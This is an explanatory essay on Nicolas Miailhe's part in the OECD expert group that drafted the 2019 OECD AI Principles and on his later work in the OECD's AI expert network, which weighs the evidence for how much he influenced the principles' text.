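# Nicolas Miailhe and the OECD AI Principles

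## The OECD AI Principles and Miailhe's seat in the group behind them

The OECD AI Principles are non-binding guidelines on artificial intelligence that 42 governments adopted on 22 May 2019. They were the first intergovernmental standard on AI. They consist of five principles for people and organisations that build and use AI systems, and five recommendations to governments. The text was developed from a proposal by the AI Group of experts at the OECD (AIGO), which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Nicolas Miailhe, founder of the think tank The Future Society, was one of the group's 55 members.

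The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based organisation of governments. Audrey Plonk, who headed its digital economy policy division, described it at an Internet Governance Forum session in Berlin as a body of 36 market economies and democracies (IGF, *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). Most of its work is analysis and statistics on economic and social policy, but it also writes international standards, including privacy guidelines dating from 1980. Formal advisory committees represent business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community. The Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP), where national delegates sit, was responsible for AI.

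The OECD's Council, where member governments take the final decisions, can issue several kinds of legal instrument, including legally binding Decisions and non-binding Recommendations. The OECD explains in the notes to its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that practice gives Recommendations "great moral force". Governments that sign up, called adherents, are expected to do their utmost to carry the text out, and a member with no intention of doing so usually abstains. The AI Recommendation contains no penalties. Its main check is that CDEP had to monitor what governments did with the text and report to the Council within five years.

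In 2018 Miailhe was running The Future Society, a think tank he started at the Harvard Kennedy School in 2014, according to the OECD's biographical page *Nicolas Miailhe*. The page also lists degrees from that school, Paris-Panthéon-Assas and Sciences Po Strasbourg. (A 2022 OECD biography with the same title describes him as a co-founder.) The think tank's AI programme, the AI Initiative, brought experts, practitioners and citizens together to build a common understanding of concepts such as explainability, according to the OECD's *AI policies and initiatives*, a chapter of a 2019 book. The chapter also has a table of more than twenty sets of AI guidelines, including one by Nicolas Economou, a special adviser to the AI Initiative. The OECD's staff therefore knew of work from Miailhe's circle, along with a great deal of other work.

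### The ten principles

The first five principles address "AI actors", meaning everyone who plays an active part in the life of an AI system, including those who only deploy or operate it. In the 2019 version they ask these actors to:

1. Use AI for the benefit of people and the planet, for example by extending human abilities, reducing inequality and protecting the natural environment.
2. Respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and build in safeguards such as the possibility for a human to decide.
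3. Be open about AI systems, so that people know when they are dealing with one, can understand an outcome that affects them and can challenge it if it harms them.
4. Keep systems robust, secure and safe, in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, with traceable data and decisions and continuous management of risk.
5. Answer for the proper working of their systems and for respecting the other four principles.

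The recommendations ask governments to:

6. Invest in AI research and development, including open datasets that are representative and respect privacy.
7. Foster the infrastructure that AI needs, and safe and fair ways of sharing data.
8. Make it easier to move AI from research into use, for instance through controlled testing, and review existing rules.
9. Equip people with the skills to work with AI, and support workers whom it displaces.
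10. Co-operate across borders on the principles themselves, on technical standards and on comparable measurements of AI.

The wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation. In four of the five principles for AI actors, what someone has to do depends on the context and on the "state of art", and several of the recommendations only ask governments to "consider" a measure. The OECD wanted a standard flexible enough to last in a fast-moving field, but this flexibility makes it hard to say when anyone has broken the standard.

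### From CDEP's decision to the Council's vote

The OECD's work on AI began two years before AIGO existed. Karine Perset, who worked on AI policy at the OECD, told the IGF session that it started after a G7 meeting in 2016, when Japan encouraged the organisation to analyse the subject and hold events on it. Makiko Yamada, a Japanese vice-minister, recalled that her government had circulated a draft list of eight principles at that meeting: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Governments therefore already had much of the vocabulary of the 2019 Principles on paper, which matters when crediting anyone who argued for transparency or accountability in 2018.

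In May 2018 CDEP agreed to form an expert group to scope principles "to foster trust in ...". The aim was a draft Recommendation in 2019.

AIGO held its first meeting in Paris on 24–25 September 2018. The Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC), which had two people in the group, reported on the meeting in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The OECD had asked the experts to contribute to the scope and content of the principles, which it expected to cover subjects ranging from democratic values to the operation of AI systems and guidelines for policy. The unions' demands included a right of explanation and more attention to collective bargaining. The Recommendation refers to internationally recognised labour rights and to "social dialogue", but not to collective bargaining. This wording may reflect the unions' demands, though other participants could also have asked for it.

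The second meeting was in November 2018, again in Paris. The third was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in January 2019, back to back with a policy congress there. World Privacy Forum's *OECD AI Expert Group; WPF delegate* gives the dates as 15–17 January and says the purpose was to continue discussing a framework of principles, so the text was not yet settled a month before the group finished.

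The group held its last meeting in Dubai on 8–9 February 2019, just before a separate roundtable on AI governance there. Juárez Mojica (2019), a commissioner of Mexico's telecommunications regulator who attended, described the meeting to the regulator's board in *Informe que presenta el Comisionado Javier Juárez Mojica*. The itinerary attached to his report schedules the meeting for Friday from ten to five and Saturday morning. The experts exhaustively reviewed the text and structure of the latest version of "Scoping Principles to Foster Trust in and Adoption of AI", and the group approved it "en lo general" (in general terms). A subgroup that Juárez Mojica co-moderated also presented a definition of AI, with explanatory diagrams for an annex. He names no other participant in his account of the meeting.

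Juárez Mojica expected the final version to go to the OECD Council for discussion and possible approval, but CDEP first drew on AIGO's document and consulted other OECD bodies to produce a draft Recommendation. The committee approved the draft at a special meeting on 14–15 March, less than five weeks after Dubai, and sent it to the Council. Ministers adopted the text on 22 May. The 42 adopting countries were the OECD's 36 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, as listed in AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

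Governments wrote the Recommendation after AIGO had written a proposal. The OECD's *Overview and agenda* (2020), a paper for a later expert meeting, says that AIGO's proposal "formed the basis" for the principles. *What are the OECD Principles on AI?*, from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, gives the same sequence, and two people from the centre sat in the group. Perset told the IGF session that the process had involved many kinds of stakeholder but that the result was an agreement between governments. Miailhe's 2022 OECD biography loosely credits AIGO with having "developed the OECD AI Principles", a common shorthand that leaves out CDEP's part.

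### Who sat in AIGO

The OECD has published a list of the group's members. Governments and the recognised advisory bodies nominated most of them, and the OECD's staff invited the rest as experts.

| Delegation | Members |
|---|---|
| National governments (23 countries) | 31 |
| European Commission | 2 |
| Business advisory committee | 4 |
| Trade union advisory committee | 2 |
| Civil society advisory council | 2 |
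| Internet technical advisory committee | 1 |
| Invited experts | 13 |
| Total | 55 |

More than half the seats in AIGO belonged to national delegations, although not every delegate was an official. Japan, for example, sent two professors. The chair, Wonki Min, was a South Korean vice-minister who also chaired CDEP, the committee that turned the group's proposal into a draft Recommendation. AIGO was therefore not independent of governments, but a seat did not commit a government to adopting the principles. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates all had people in the group, and none was among the 42 countries that adopted the principles in May 2019.

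Miailhe appears as one of thirteen invited experts. His entry reads "Co-Founder of AI Initiative", followed by "civil society", and does not mention The Future Society. The other invited experts included Jack Clark of OpenAI, Verity Harding of DeepMind, two researchers from MIT, two from the Berkman Klein Center, Moez Chakchouk of UNESCO and Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum. The invitation suggests that the OECD's staff thought Miailhe had something to add, but it also means that he did not represent a constituency. Civil society's official seats went to its advisory council, which sent Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the council's secretary, Suso Baleato.

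The group had two subgroups, each with two co-moderators. Juárez Mojica and Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, led the one on what AI is. Jim Kurose of the US National Science Foundation and Nozha Boujemaa of the French research institute INRIA led the one on the AI system lifecycle. Miailhe was not a co-moderator, though being an invited expert did not rule him out, since Boujemaa was one too. The list does not show which other members took part in either subgroup.

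### The definition and the lifecycle

Juárez Mojica's subgroup wanted a definition that was technically sound, that non-specialists could understand and that would remain valid as the technology advanced. It started from a simple model of a machine in an environment, which OECD's *How artificial intelligence works* describes in three parts. Sensors collect raw data. An "operational logic" interprets the data in light of a set of objectives and produces a prediction, recommendation or decision. Actuators then change the environment based on that output. Sensors and actuators can be either machines or people. In credit scoring, for instance, the system takes in borrowers' data and human-written rules and produces a score, with the objective of approving or refusing a loan.

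According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, AIGO's written definition describes an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing a real or virtual environment, in order to meet objectives set by humans. The system perceives its environment through inputs from machines or people, abstracts these perceptions into a model, and uses the model to work out options. The abstraction can be automatic, as in machine learning, or done by hand, so the definition covers older rule-based programs as well as neural networks. AIGO also stated that AI systems vary in their autonomy.

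In the OECD Recommendation, governments kept the opening and closing parts of the experts' definition almost word for word but dropped the passage on mechanism. The resulting definition covers what an AI system does but not how it works inside, which fits the wish for a text that would not date quickly. Governments still revised the definition in 2023, and the European Union and the United States are among those that now use OECD-style definitions in their laws or guidance.

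The second subgroup's model divides an AI system's life into four phases. The first covers planning and design, data collection and processing, and model building. Verification and validation come next, then deployment, then operation and monitoring. The phases often repeat and need not follow in strict order; developers may, for example, return to the data after monitoring. The Recommendation adds that the decision to retire a system can come at any point in the last phase.

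The lifecycle model determines whom the principles address. The Recommendation defines AI actors by their active role in the lifecycle, so a bank that buys and runs a scoring system has responsibilities alongside the company that built it. Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft, another AIGO member, told the IGF session that this recognition was the unique part of the process. The fourth principle also uses the model, since it recommends risk management in every phase.

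The OECD published the group's work under its own name on 15 November 2019, as *Scoping the OECD AI principles*. In the acknowledgements of the book *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, Perset, Nishigata and Aranda thank AIGO's members as a group and then seven people by name for their input and feedback. The seven include all four co-moderators, as well as Nguyen and the invited expert Michel Morvan, but not Miailhe. These thanks are for help with the book, so they are little evidence of who spoke up in the meetings.

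## What Miailhe argued for while the principles were being written

Miailhe's main early work on AI policy is *The Policy Challenges of Automation*, an article about jobs from December 2017, nine months before AIGO first met. Miailhe (2017) wrote that automation could replace old work with new work and raise incomes, or it could cause mass unemployment and hollow out the middle class. The available forecasts could not settle the question. An OECD study of tasks within jobs had estimated that 9 percent of jobs could be automated, while the researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who looked at whole occupations, had put the figure at 47 percent of US jobs over two decades. Miailhe concluded that the outcome would depend mainly on how societies responded.

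He expected income to shift from labour to capital, so he thought progressive taxes would probably be needed. He was sceptical of a narrow tax on robots, which Bill Gates had recently supported, because it could slow growth and lead to legal challenges. He also wanted governments to reform social security and perhaps reinvent it. Since nobody could say which jobs AI would affect most, or separate its effects from those of globalisation, he thought policies should at first cover the whole economy. People who often changed jobs would also need fair access to credit, healthcare and pensions, which in many countries depended on the employer.

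Miailhe took no side on some of the most disputed questions. He set out the arguments for and against a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, and looked forward to the results of a Finnish experiment. He listed stronger collective bargaining among the "more moderate" options without endorsing it.

He was more definite about training. He argued that governments should spend more on helping people back into work and fund this by taxing capital. He cited a White House estimate that a sixfold increase in US funding for job training, enough to match Germany's spending as a share of GDP, could retrain another 2.5 million people a year. He recommended testing programmes first and judging them by participants' earnings as well as by whether they found work. He also wanted schools to teach data and AI literacy, and civic education to cover the governance of AI.

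The article has much less on the subjects of the first five OECD principles. Its abstract calls for rules to prevent algorithmic discrimination and privacy abuses and to ensure "control and accountability", but the body develops none of these points. The article is therefore good evidence of Miailhe's views on labour and welfare but offers little evidence of what he would have wanted in a principle on transparency or safety.

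### The race to the ethical bottom

In 2018 Miailhe turned to relations between states. He helped propose a workshop on the global governance of AI for that year's Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting on internet policy. His co-organisers were Arohi Jain of The Future Society and Charlotte Renauld of DATAIA, a French data science institute. Miailhe was to moderate. The planned speakers included Anne Carblanc of the OECD and two people who also sat in AIGO: Cyrus Hodes, an adviser to the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, and Nozha Boujemaa.

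The workshop probably never took place. It does not appear in the IGF (2018) selection results or the final programme, and the IGF index has no transcript for it. The proposal is evidence of what the three organisers wanted to discuss, but it does not show who wrote which passage.

In the IGF proposal, the organisers argued that firms and states competing to develop AI may innovate faster at the expense of ethical and safety standards. Differences in regulation make this worse. Some countries accept more risk for the sake of growth (the organisers' example was India), while others, such as those in Europe, give more weight to privacy and security. Without international coordination, the organisers feared "a race to the ethical bottom".

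The organisers proposed combining soft law, such as codes of conduct and technical standards, with hard law (regulation). The two work on different timescales and involve different people, so each could do what the other could not. They also wanted to discuss "governance through algorithms", which means using AI itself for tasks such as audits and investigations.

On 20 December 2018, between AIGO's second and third meetings, Miailhe published a shorter piece alone, a post for the United Nations University titled *AI & Global Governance* (Miailhe, 2018). In it he argued for an intergovernmental panel on AI. He wrote that global governance had to balance useful innovation against risk, and that standards should make citizens aware of their rights and protections. France and Canada had announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence earlier that month, according to SSTI's *Global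 panel planned to study changes wrought by AI*.

### The Global Civic Debate and the Dubai roundtable

The Future Society also collected other people's views through its Global Civic Debate, which ran for seven months on an online forum in five languages, along with 21 events. The partners included the engineering association IEEE, the French data protection authority and the Tencent Research Institute. About 2,200 people took part and 702 of them wrote contributions, according to The Future Society's *A Global Civic Debate on Governing the Rise of Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

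The workshop organisers credited the debate with more than 3,300 policy proposals, which is too high. The Future Society counted 1,291 written proposals and 2,074 votes, a total of 3,365, so the organisers' figure probably combines the two. The Future Society also chose which insights to publish and did not report how much support each one had, so the published recommendations are best read as its own synthesis.

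The Future Society wanted an intergovernmental panel to assess the facts about AI. It also wanted international technical standards and a study of whether treaties were needed on matters such as data flows and autonomous weapons. It proposed a regulated global exchange for data and a centre for applying AI to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. For workers, it recommended that unions, employers and governments invest together in lifelong training, and that researchers model the cost of new social safety nets for different countries.

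The Global Governance of AI Roundtable was a meeting of experts at the World Government Summit in Dubai. The first one, in February 2018, drew more than 100 people from over 20 countries. According to the workshop proposal, The Future Society led the organising on a commission from the UAE's minister for AI. Papers attached to Juárez Mojica's report list the main findings of 2018: participants considered some human agency essential and suggested regulatory sandboxes (controlled settings for trying out new technology), data exchanges, and measures of AI's impact that look beyond GDP.

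The second roundtable took place on 10 February 2019, the day after AIGO finished its last meeting, in the same hotel complex. World Government Summit's *Governance of A.I. Roundtable* gives the attendance as 250. It is less clear who organised the roundtable. The Future Society wrote in September 2018 that it was developing it with the UAE government as a yearly event, but the preparatory papers refer only to "the GGAR team". Havrda (2019), who chaired one of the sessions, does not name an organiser either in *Takeaways from the World Government Summit 2019*.

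The list of topics suggests that The Future Society probably helped plan the 2019 session, though Miailhe's personal role is even less certain. One group of topics was titled "Making the AI Revolution Work for Everyone", which is also a heading in Miailhe's 2017 article, and others covered an international panel and AI for the Sustainable Development Goals. The shared venue is weaker evidence, because the UAE's AI ministry hosted AIGO's meeting, according to the OECD's list of members.

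The 2019 session came too late to influence AIGO's proposal. The preparations could have influenced it, since the roundtable's expert groups planned calls between November and January, while AIGO was still working. Some people also took part in both AIGO and the roundtable, so either group could have picked up ideas from the other. Juárez Mojica joined four of the discussions in Dubai, and Christina Colclough, who represented the trade unions in AIGO, attended Havrda's session on economic and social change.

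### Comparison with the 2019 text

The table sets these positions beside the ten principles. Only those under Miailhe's name are his alone.

| OECD text of 2019 | Earlier position | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inclusive growth and well-being | Miailhe: avoid an "explosion in inequalities" | The OECD text has no redistributive measures |
| 2. Human rights and fairness | Miailhe: prevent algorithmic discrimination and privacy abuses | The OECD text also covers labour rights and human control |
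| 3. Transparency | The Future Society: put more resources into explainability | The OECD text adds a way to challenge outcomes |
| 4. Robustness and safety | IGF proposal: competition may lower safety standards | The OECD text relies on traceability and risk management |
| 5. Accountability | Miailhe: ensure control and accountability | The OECD text ties accountability to each actor's role |
| 6. Research and development | Miailhe: invest in AI skills; research is moving from universities to companies | The OECD text encourages private investment and does not mention this shift |
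| 7. Infrastructure and data | The Future Society: create a global data exchange | The OECD text suggests data trusts |
| 8. Policy environment | 2018 roundtable: use regulatory sandboxes | Little difference |
| 9. Skills and jobs | Miailhe: retrain workers, reform social security, tax capital | The OECD text has the training but not the taxes |
| 10. International co-operation | The Future Society: develop standards, a panel and possibly treaties | The OECD text has the standards but no new panel or treaty |

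The two sides shared most of their aims but had less in common on how to achieve them. In the preamble to the Recommendation, governments wrote of "turning AI trustworthiness into a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". They hoped that the market would reward trustworthy AI, whereas the workshop organisers feared that competition would wear standards down.

The Recommendation only partly matches Miailhe's position on soft and hard law. It is soft law, in which governments noted that existing laws on human rights, data protection and competition are already relevant to AI, and that some frameworks might need new approaches. They agreed to review their rules "as appropriate", which falls well short of a plan for new regulation.

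### Displaced workers as an example

Miailhe argued that AI would move income from labour to capital and make many jobs insecure. Workers would therefore have to change occupation several times in their lives, and would need training and social protection that followed them from job to job. He argued that governments should pay for the training by taxing capital, and should use progressive taxes to limit inequality.

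The first OECD principle includes the argument's aim, as it lists reducing "economic, social, gender and other inequalities" as one example of a beneficial outcome. But the principle is addressed to all stakeholders, most of whom cannot tax or run a welfare system.

The ninth item, on the labour market, is addressed to governments and comes closer to the second step. The OECD text recommends a "fair transition" for workers through training during their working lives, support for those displaced by AI, and access to new opportunities. It also recommends that governments aim for the benefits of AI to be "broadly and fairly shared".

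The Recommendation omits the third step. It does not mention taxes, redistribution, social security or a basic income, and it does not specify who should pay for the training. It also leaves out benefits that workers can carry between jobs, unless "support" includes them. One possible reason is that the OECD limited the text to issues specific to AI, while tax and welfare reform would affect the whole economy. Still, Miailhe had treated these reforms as central, so the 2019 text contains the less contentious half of his programme.

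### From likeness to influence

The trade unions have a stronger claim than Miailhe to have influenced the text on training and transitions, although its likeness to what he argued for could suggest his influence. In a briefing of 14 November 2017, TUAC (2017) asked for "just transition" principles, a framework unions had first developed for climate policy, to accompany the spread of AI. The unions also wanted productivity gains to be shared fairly. The briefing refers to TUAC recommendations from February of that year.

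When AIGO first met, the unions' priorities included funded transition plans for workers and lifelong training that unions would help design. TUAC complained at the time that many policy proposals "start and end with education and training".

The wording is also closer to the unions' language than to Miailhe's. "Fair transition" resembles their "just transition", and "social dialogue" is a standard term for talks between unions, employers and governments. Miailhe's article uses the phrase "viable professional transitions" and mentions bargaining only as one option among several. When the OECD released the Recommendation, the unions welcomed both phrases in TUAC's *OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence calls for a "fair transition"* and pointed out that they had taken part in developing the Recommendation.

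Others besides the unions were concerned with AI's effect on work. Jobs and skills had been on the agenda of an OECD conference in October 2017, according to the OECD's *AI*, and an official from Germany's labour ministry sat in AIGO. At a forum session in December 2017, a Japanese speaker described his government's work on AI's risks for job creation and the changes needed in education, according to Digital Watch's *AI*. The OECD also had its own research on employment, and Miailhe had drawn on OECD research in 2017. In its 2019 *Employment Outlook*, the OECD called for a "Transition Agenda" with more social dialogue, as reported in TUAC's *OECD's Employment Outlook calls for a transition agenda that works for all* (2019). The book came out after CDEP had approved the draft Recommendation, so it could not have been a source for the draft, but it shows that the idea had support inside the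 OECD.

Ideas that few others were promoting would be better evidence of his influence, but they are mostly absent from the 2019 text. It does not include taxes on capital to fund retraining, a global data exchange, or a centre for the Sustainable Development Goals. It also does not use The Future Society's definition of AI as systems driven by big data, centred on machine learning and powered by supercomputing. The definition that AIGO proposed also covers programs with hand-written rules.

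The intergovernmental panel is a less clear case. The Future Society supported one in September 2018, before France and Canada announced theirs. The Recommendation encourages international initiatives to build "long-term expertise on AI", which is compatible with a panel but does not require one. The OECD's background notes mention the French and Canadian panel as work under way elsewhere.

Miailhe may still have contributed in the meetings. He could have supported the unions' proposals, argued over wording or helped settle a disagreement without the final text showing it. The best evidence would be drafts with members' comments or minutes that name the speakers.

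## His work in the OECD's expert network since 2020

Miailhe's work for the OECD is easier to trace after 2019, because reports from the expert groups usually name their contributors. Most of it took place in or around the OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI), which succeeded AIGO. He spoke at a launch event and in a working group in 2020, wrote for the OECD's blog with colleagues, and commented on a paper about AI incidents.

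### How the network advises the OECD

CDEP agreed to create ONE AI in July 2019 to help put the principles into practice. The network first worked on how to classify AI systems, how AI actors could follow the first five principles, and how governments could follow the five recommendations. According to the OECD (2020), it included representatives of 30 countries, the European Commission and the same four advisory bodies as in AIGO. An undated notice, ALLAI's *Catelijne Muller becomes member of OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE.AI)*, gives the membership as 88.

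Members join as they did in AIGO, by nomination or by invitation from OECD staff, who look for special expertise or a better balance in a group. The OECD (2024) set out the rules in its terms of reference for participants. Each member country can nominate up to two members per group. Membership lasts a year, and the co-chairs decide whether to renew it based on the member's interest and attendance and the expertise the group needs. Members are unpaid. A group usually meets online for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks.

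The groups cannot make official decisions or issue guidance for the OECD. They aim for full consensus but can accept "rough consensus", in which more than half agree and a minority objects. If a group reaches neither, the OECD's staff may describe the disagreement in a report. Staff led the drafting of the three reports discussed below, and a body of governments approved each one. A member could therefore influence a report through comments without writing any of it. The 2024 rules also bar published meeting summaries from naming speakers without their consent, so outsiders can learn little about what any one member argued.

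In early 2022 CDEP turned the group on national AI policies into an official body, the Working Party on AI Governance. It is also abbreviated AIGO, but its members are mainly national officials nominated by governments, according to the OECD's page on the working party. Miailhe belonged to the earlier AIGO. The group on classification has also closed, and newer groups deal with subjects such as AI incidents.

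### The Observatory launch and a talk on consultation

ONE AI held its first meeting in Paris on 26–27 February 2020. The meeting ended with the launch of the OECD AI Policy Observatory, a website that collects national AI policies and data on AI. Miailhe was one of five speakers on a panel about what the Observatory should do next. The others were Jack Clark of OpenAI, Taylor Reynolds of MIT, Michael Sellitto of Stanford and David Sadek of the French electronics company Thales.

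The OECD described the panellists as stakeholders interested in contributing to the Observatory. Organisations that were already supplying data, such as Microsoft and LinkedIn, had a separate panel. The OECD's summary quotes Sellitto, who wanted the OECD to be a "centre of gravity" for the many AI initiatives around the world, but it does not report Miailhe's ideas. His place on the panel suggests little more than that the OECD saw him as a possible partner.

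An early OECD book of members' biographies calls Miailhe a co-convener of the yearly Dubai roundtable and says that Cyrus Hodes, his colleague at The Future Society, led it. This makes it more likely that both men helped organise the 2019 session, although the book does not discuss that session separately.

On 29 June 2020 Miailhe gave a talk called "Consultations and AI policy design" to the working group on national AI policies. The meeting also covered Singapore's AI strategy, AI for small companies and Canadian policy. He had relevant experience, since The Future Society had run the Global Civic Debate and he was co-convening the AI Civic Forum, a project with UNESCO and the Canadian research institute Mila.

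The working group's report, *State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles*, came out a year later. In it, Galindo-Romero, Perset and Nishigata (2021), who all worked for the OECD, thank Miailhe among the experts who presented their work, and list him and Hodes as members of the group.

It is hard to say what in the report came from his talk. The report discusses public consultation and mentions the AI Civic Forum as a way to engage the public through deliberative democracy. But the passage cites a talk that Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher at the Université de Montréal, gave eleven days after Miailhe's. Dilhac distinguished between collecting people's existing opinions, bringing people together to deliberate and reach a decision, and having citizens help write the norms. He was also an associate member of Mila, so the reference to the forum could have come from either man.

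### Testing the OECD's classification framework

Miailhe's name appears on at least two posts on the AI Wonk, the OECD's blog for network members and guests, according to the OECD's list of posts by Samuel Curtis of The Future Society. Both are about the OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems, which was meant to help governments compare different kinds of AI. The version used in the posts described a system by its context, its data and input, its model, and its task and output. It covered, for example, who uses the system, how the data were collected and how autonomously the system acts.

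In *Survey* (2021), Curtis, Adriana Bora, Rui Wang and Miailhe invited people who had developed AI systems for the COVID-19 pandemic to describe those systems using the framework. The post appeared on 26 July, and the survey closed a week later. *Survey* argued that companies, researchers and regulators lacked a common language for AI. Companies wrote about what their products could do but often left out technical details, while academics gave the details but said little about real-world use.

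The Future Society identified 66 AI systems through the survey and its own research. Curtis, Bora and colleagues, with Miailhe as research director, described the results in a report for the 2021 summit of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). A committee of GPAI experts reduced the 66 systems to a shortlist of 26 and picked 11 as candidates for partnerships. The candidates included DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and a contact-tracing app from Mila designed to give users a daily risk score.

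In April 2022, Curtis and Miailhe drew lessons from the exercise in *Three takeaways from classifying AI systems designed to fight the COVID-19 pandemic*. They found the framework reliable overall and told the OECD about a few possible improvements. The framework could not measure how much good a system had done, so the team had to add its own questions about performance, the people involved and barriers to use.

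They also had trouble finding basic facts about many of the systems. Companies sometimes made exaggerated or false claims about how widely their tools were used. Curtis and Miailhe thought the information would not improve much unless developers had incentives to report, and called for a mix of hard law, soft law and self-regulation. Miailhe and his co-organisers had proposed a similar mix in 2018, but the 2022 post gives a more practical reason, which is that regulators cannot oversee systems they do not know about.

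The pandemic project is the most detailed example of Miailhe's team contributing to an OECD tool after 2019. The survey was timed to support the OECD's public consultation on the framework, while the OECD could still change it. The framework later had five dimensions, including a separate one for effects on people and the planet, but the posts do not specify which improvements the team suggested. Curtis managed the project and was the lead author of both posts, so the ideas in them cannot be credited to Miailhe alone.

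### GPAI and its merger with the OECD's work

Governments launched GPAI in June 2020 to carry out research and pilot projects on responsible AI, and the OECD hosted its secretariat. The Future Society wrote a report on the pandemic for GPAI that year, and the report's credits list Miailhe on the project team. Its recommendations included a central portal for research across disciplines and small task forces that could react quickly.

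GPAI's pandemic subgroup started a new project in June 2021 based on these two recommendations, according to the 2021 post. It then chose The Future Society to build the collection of AI systems. This is a clearer case of influence than anything known about Miailhe's time in AIGO, because a recommendation led to a decision and a product. However, the account comes from The Future Society's staff, and the decision concerned a research project, not the OECD AI Principles. Hodes also sat on the project's steering group, so the think tank had ties to the body that chose it.

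Miailhe also co-led GPAI's committee on climate action and biodiversity and represented civil society on its Steering Committee, according to his 2022 OECD biography. In ONE AI, by contrast, he was an invited expert, as he had been in AIGO.

OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* describes how GPAI and the OECD countries' work on AI later merged under the GPAI name. The OECD presents the partnership as a way to put into practice the kind of AI described in its Recommendation. The merged partnership was working by December 2024, when it approved an OECD paper on AI incidents. Miailhe's current OECD profile still lists him as an appointed expert to GPAI but doesn't mention the climate committee or the Steering Committee.

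### Incidents, compute and risk

The OECD profile lists Miailhe in three expert groups: AI incidents, AI compute, and AI risk and accountability. It does not include the dates he joined. Of the three groups, he is known to have contributed only to the work of the incidents group.

The OECD set up the incidents group in January 2023 because countries had no common way to record harm from AI, which made it harder for them to learn from each other. The group first worked on definitions. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

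In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) then worked out what a report should contain. They collected 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's classification framework, its portal on product recalls, its AI Incidents Monitor (which finds cases in the news), and the independent AI Incidents Database. They kept those that appeared in at least three sources and added others that gave essential details. The result was 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory.

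The reporting framework is meant to complement national rules. Countries can use it for voluntary or compulsory reporting and decide how to respond to an incident. It does not include guidance for developers on preventing incidents. The OECD planned to let people submit cases directly to its monitor, to test the criteria and make the data less dependent on news coverage.

According to its acknowledgements, the paper "benefitted significantly" from the spoken and written contributions of more than 40 people, including Miailhe. The acknowledgements do not describe his contributions. They list his affiliation as The Future Society, although he stopped being its chief executive in December 2023, according to a copy of its page about him. The group reviewed drafts between February and October 2024. He may have contributed before he left, or the OECD may have kept his old affiliation.

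Nicolas Moës of The Future Society is thanked separately. The think tank continued to work on AI incidents without Miailhe as its head. The Future Society (2026) reports that its Athens Roundtable, an AI governance conference held in London in December 2025, built partly on a workshop about AI incidents with GPAI and OECD experts.

The compute group deals with the hardware and software needed to train and run AI models. Many governments had adopted AI strategies without checking whether their countries had enough of either. OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) recommends that they plan for three things:

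- capacity, meaning how much computing power is available and how much of it is used;
- effectiveness, which depends on skilled people, policy, innovation and access;
- resilience, which covers security, sovereignty and environmental sustainability.

The blueprint warns of growing gaps between countries. It also warns of growing gaps within them, because companies had gained more from the latest computing resources than universities and public research institutes had. It could not rank countries because the available data rarely separated AI computing from computing in general. According to The Living Library, a later OECD paper used the blueprint's approach to estimate where public cloud computing for AI is located.

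Miailhe's membership in the group is established, but it is not yet clear whether he contributed to the blueprint. Its acknowledgements name Hodes but not Miailhe. The OECD also thanks unnamed people who gave interviews or filled in a survey, and he could have been one of them. He could also have joined the group after the blueprint was finished.

The same is true of the group on AI risk and accountability. It works on how to manage the risks of AI and hold everyone involved accountable for their part, so it is the closest of the three to the fourth and fifth principles. The profile does not link Miailhe to any particular report from the group.

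### PRISM Eval and the "civil society" label

After leaving The Future Society, Miailhe ran PRISM Eval, a Paris start-up he had co-founded. It tests advanced AI models and studies how they work internally. He also co-founded AI Safety Connect, which brings different groups together to improve international coordination on the safety of advanced AI. The two ventures show how far his focus had moved towards safety since his 2017 article, which was mostly about jobs.

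In November 2026 his OECD profile listed him as PRISM Eval's chief executive but still gave his "stakeholder type" as civil society. This label describes the part of society a member comes from, not who nominated them, a distinction the OECD had already made in its list of AIGO members.

The label suited Miailhe better when he headed a think tank than it does now that he heads a start-up. It could still refer to AI Safety Connect, or the OECD may not have updated it. Under the 2024 rules, members have to report a change of job, and the OECD's staff and any nominating body then decide whether the member should stay. The OECD knew about his new job, since the profile lists it, but the profile doesn't show whether anyone reconsidered the label.

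A company that tests AI models could gain from rules that require testing, and a reader who sees only "civil society" might miss this interest. The OECD expects members to avoid even the appearance of a conflict and allows them to withdraw from a discussion. There is no indication that Miailhe had to withdraw.

It is uncertain whether he is still an active member. The profile was online in late November 2026 and lists his groups in the present tense, but it does not show when his current one-year term began or whether the co-chairs renewed it. His last known contribution was to the incidents paper, which the OECD finished in 2024 and published in 2025.

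## How far the principles have been taken up, and how Miailhe judges it

Miailhe is not known to have publicly assessed how well governments or companies have carried out the OECD AI Principles. He has talked a good deal about AI governance in general, and he mentioned the principles in passing in one interview.

In *Interview with Nicolas Miailhe*, Mac Donald (2023) asked Miailhe which AI definitions people agreed on least. He replied that the definition of AI itself was "hotly contested everywhere we see it", including in the OECD and G20 principles and in the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft. He said expert groups coped by splitting the problem into smaller pieces on which practitioners, investors and developers could agree. The interview appeared in July 2023, four months before the OECD replaced its definition, so his criticism concerns the old wording. It doesn't address whether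 anyone was following the principles.

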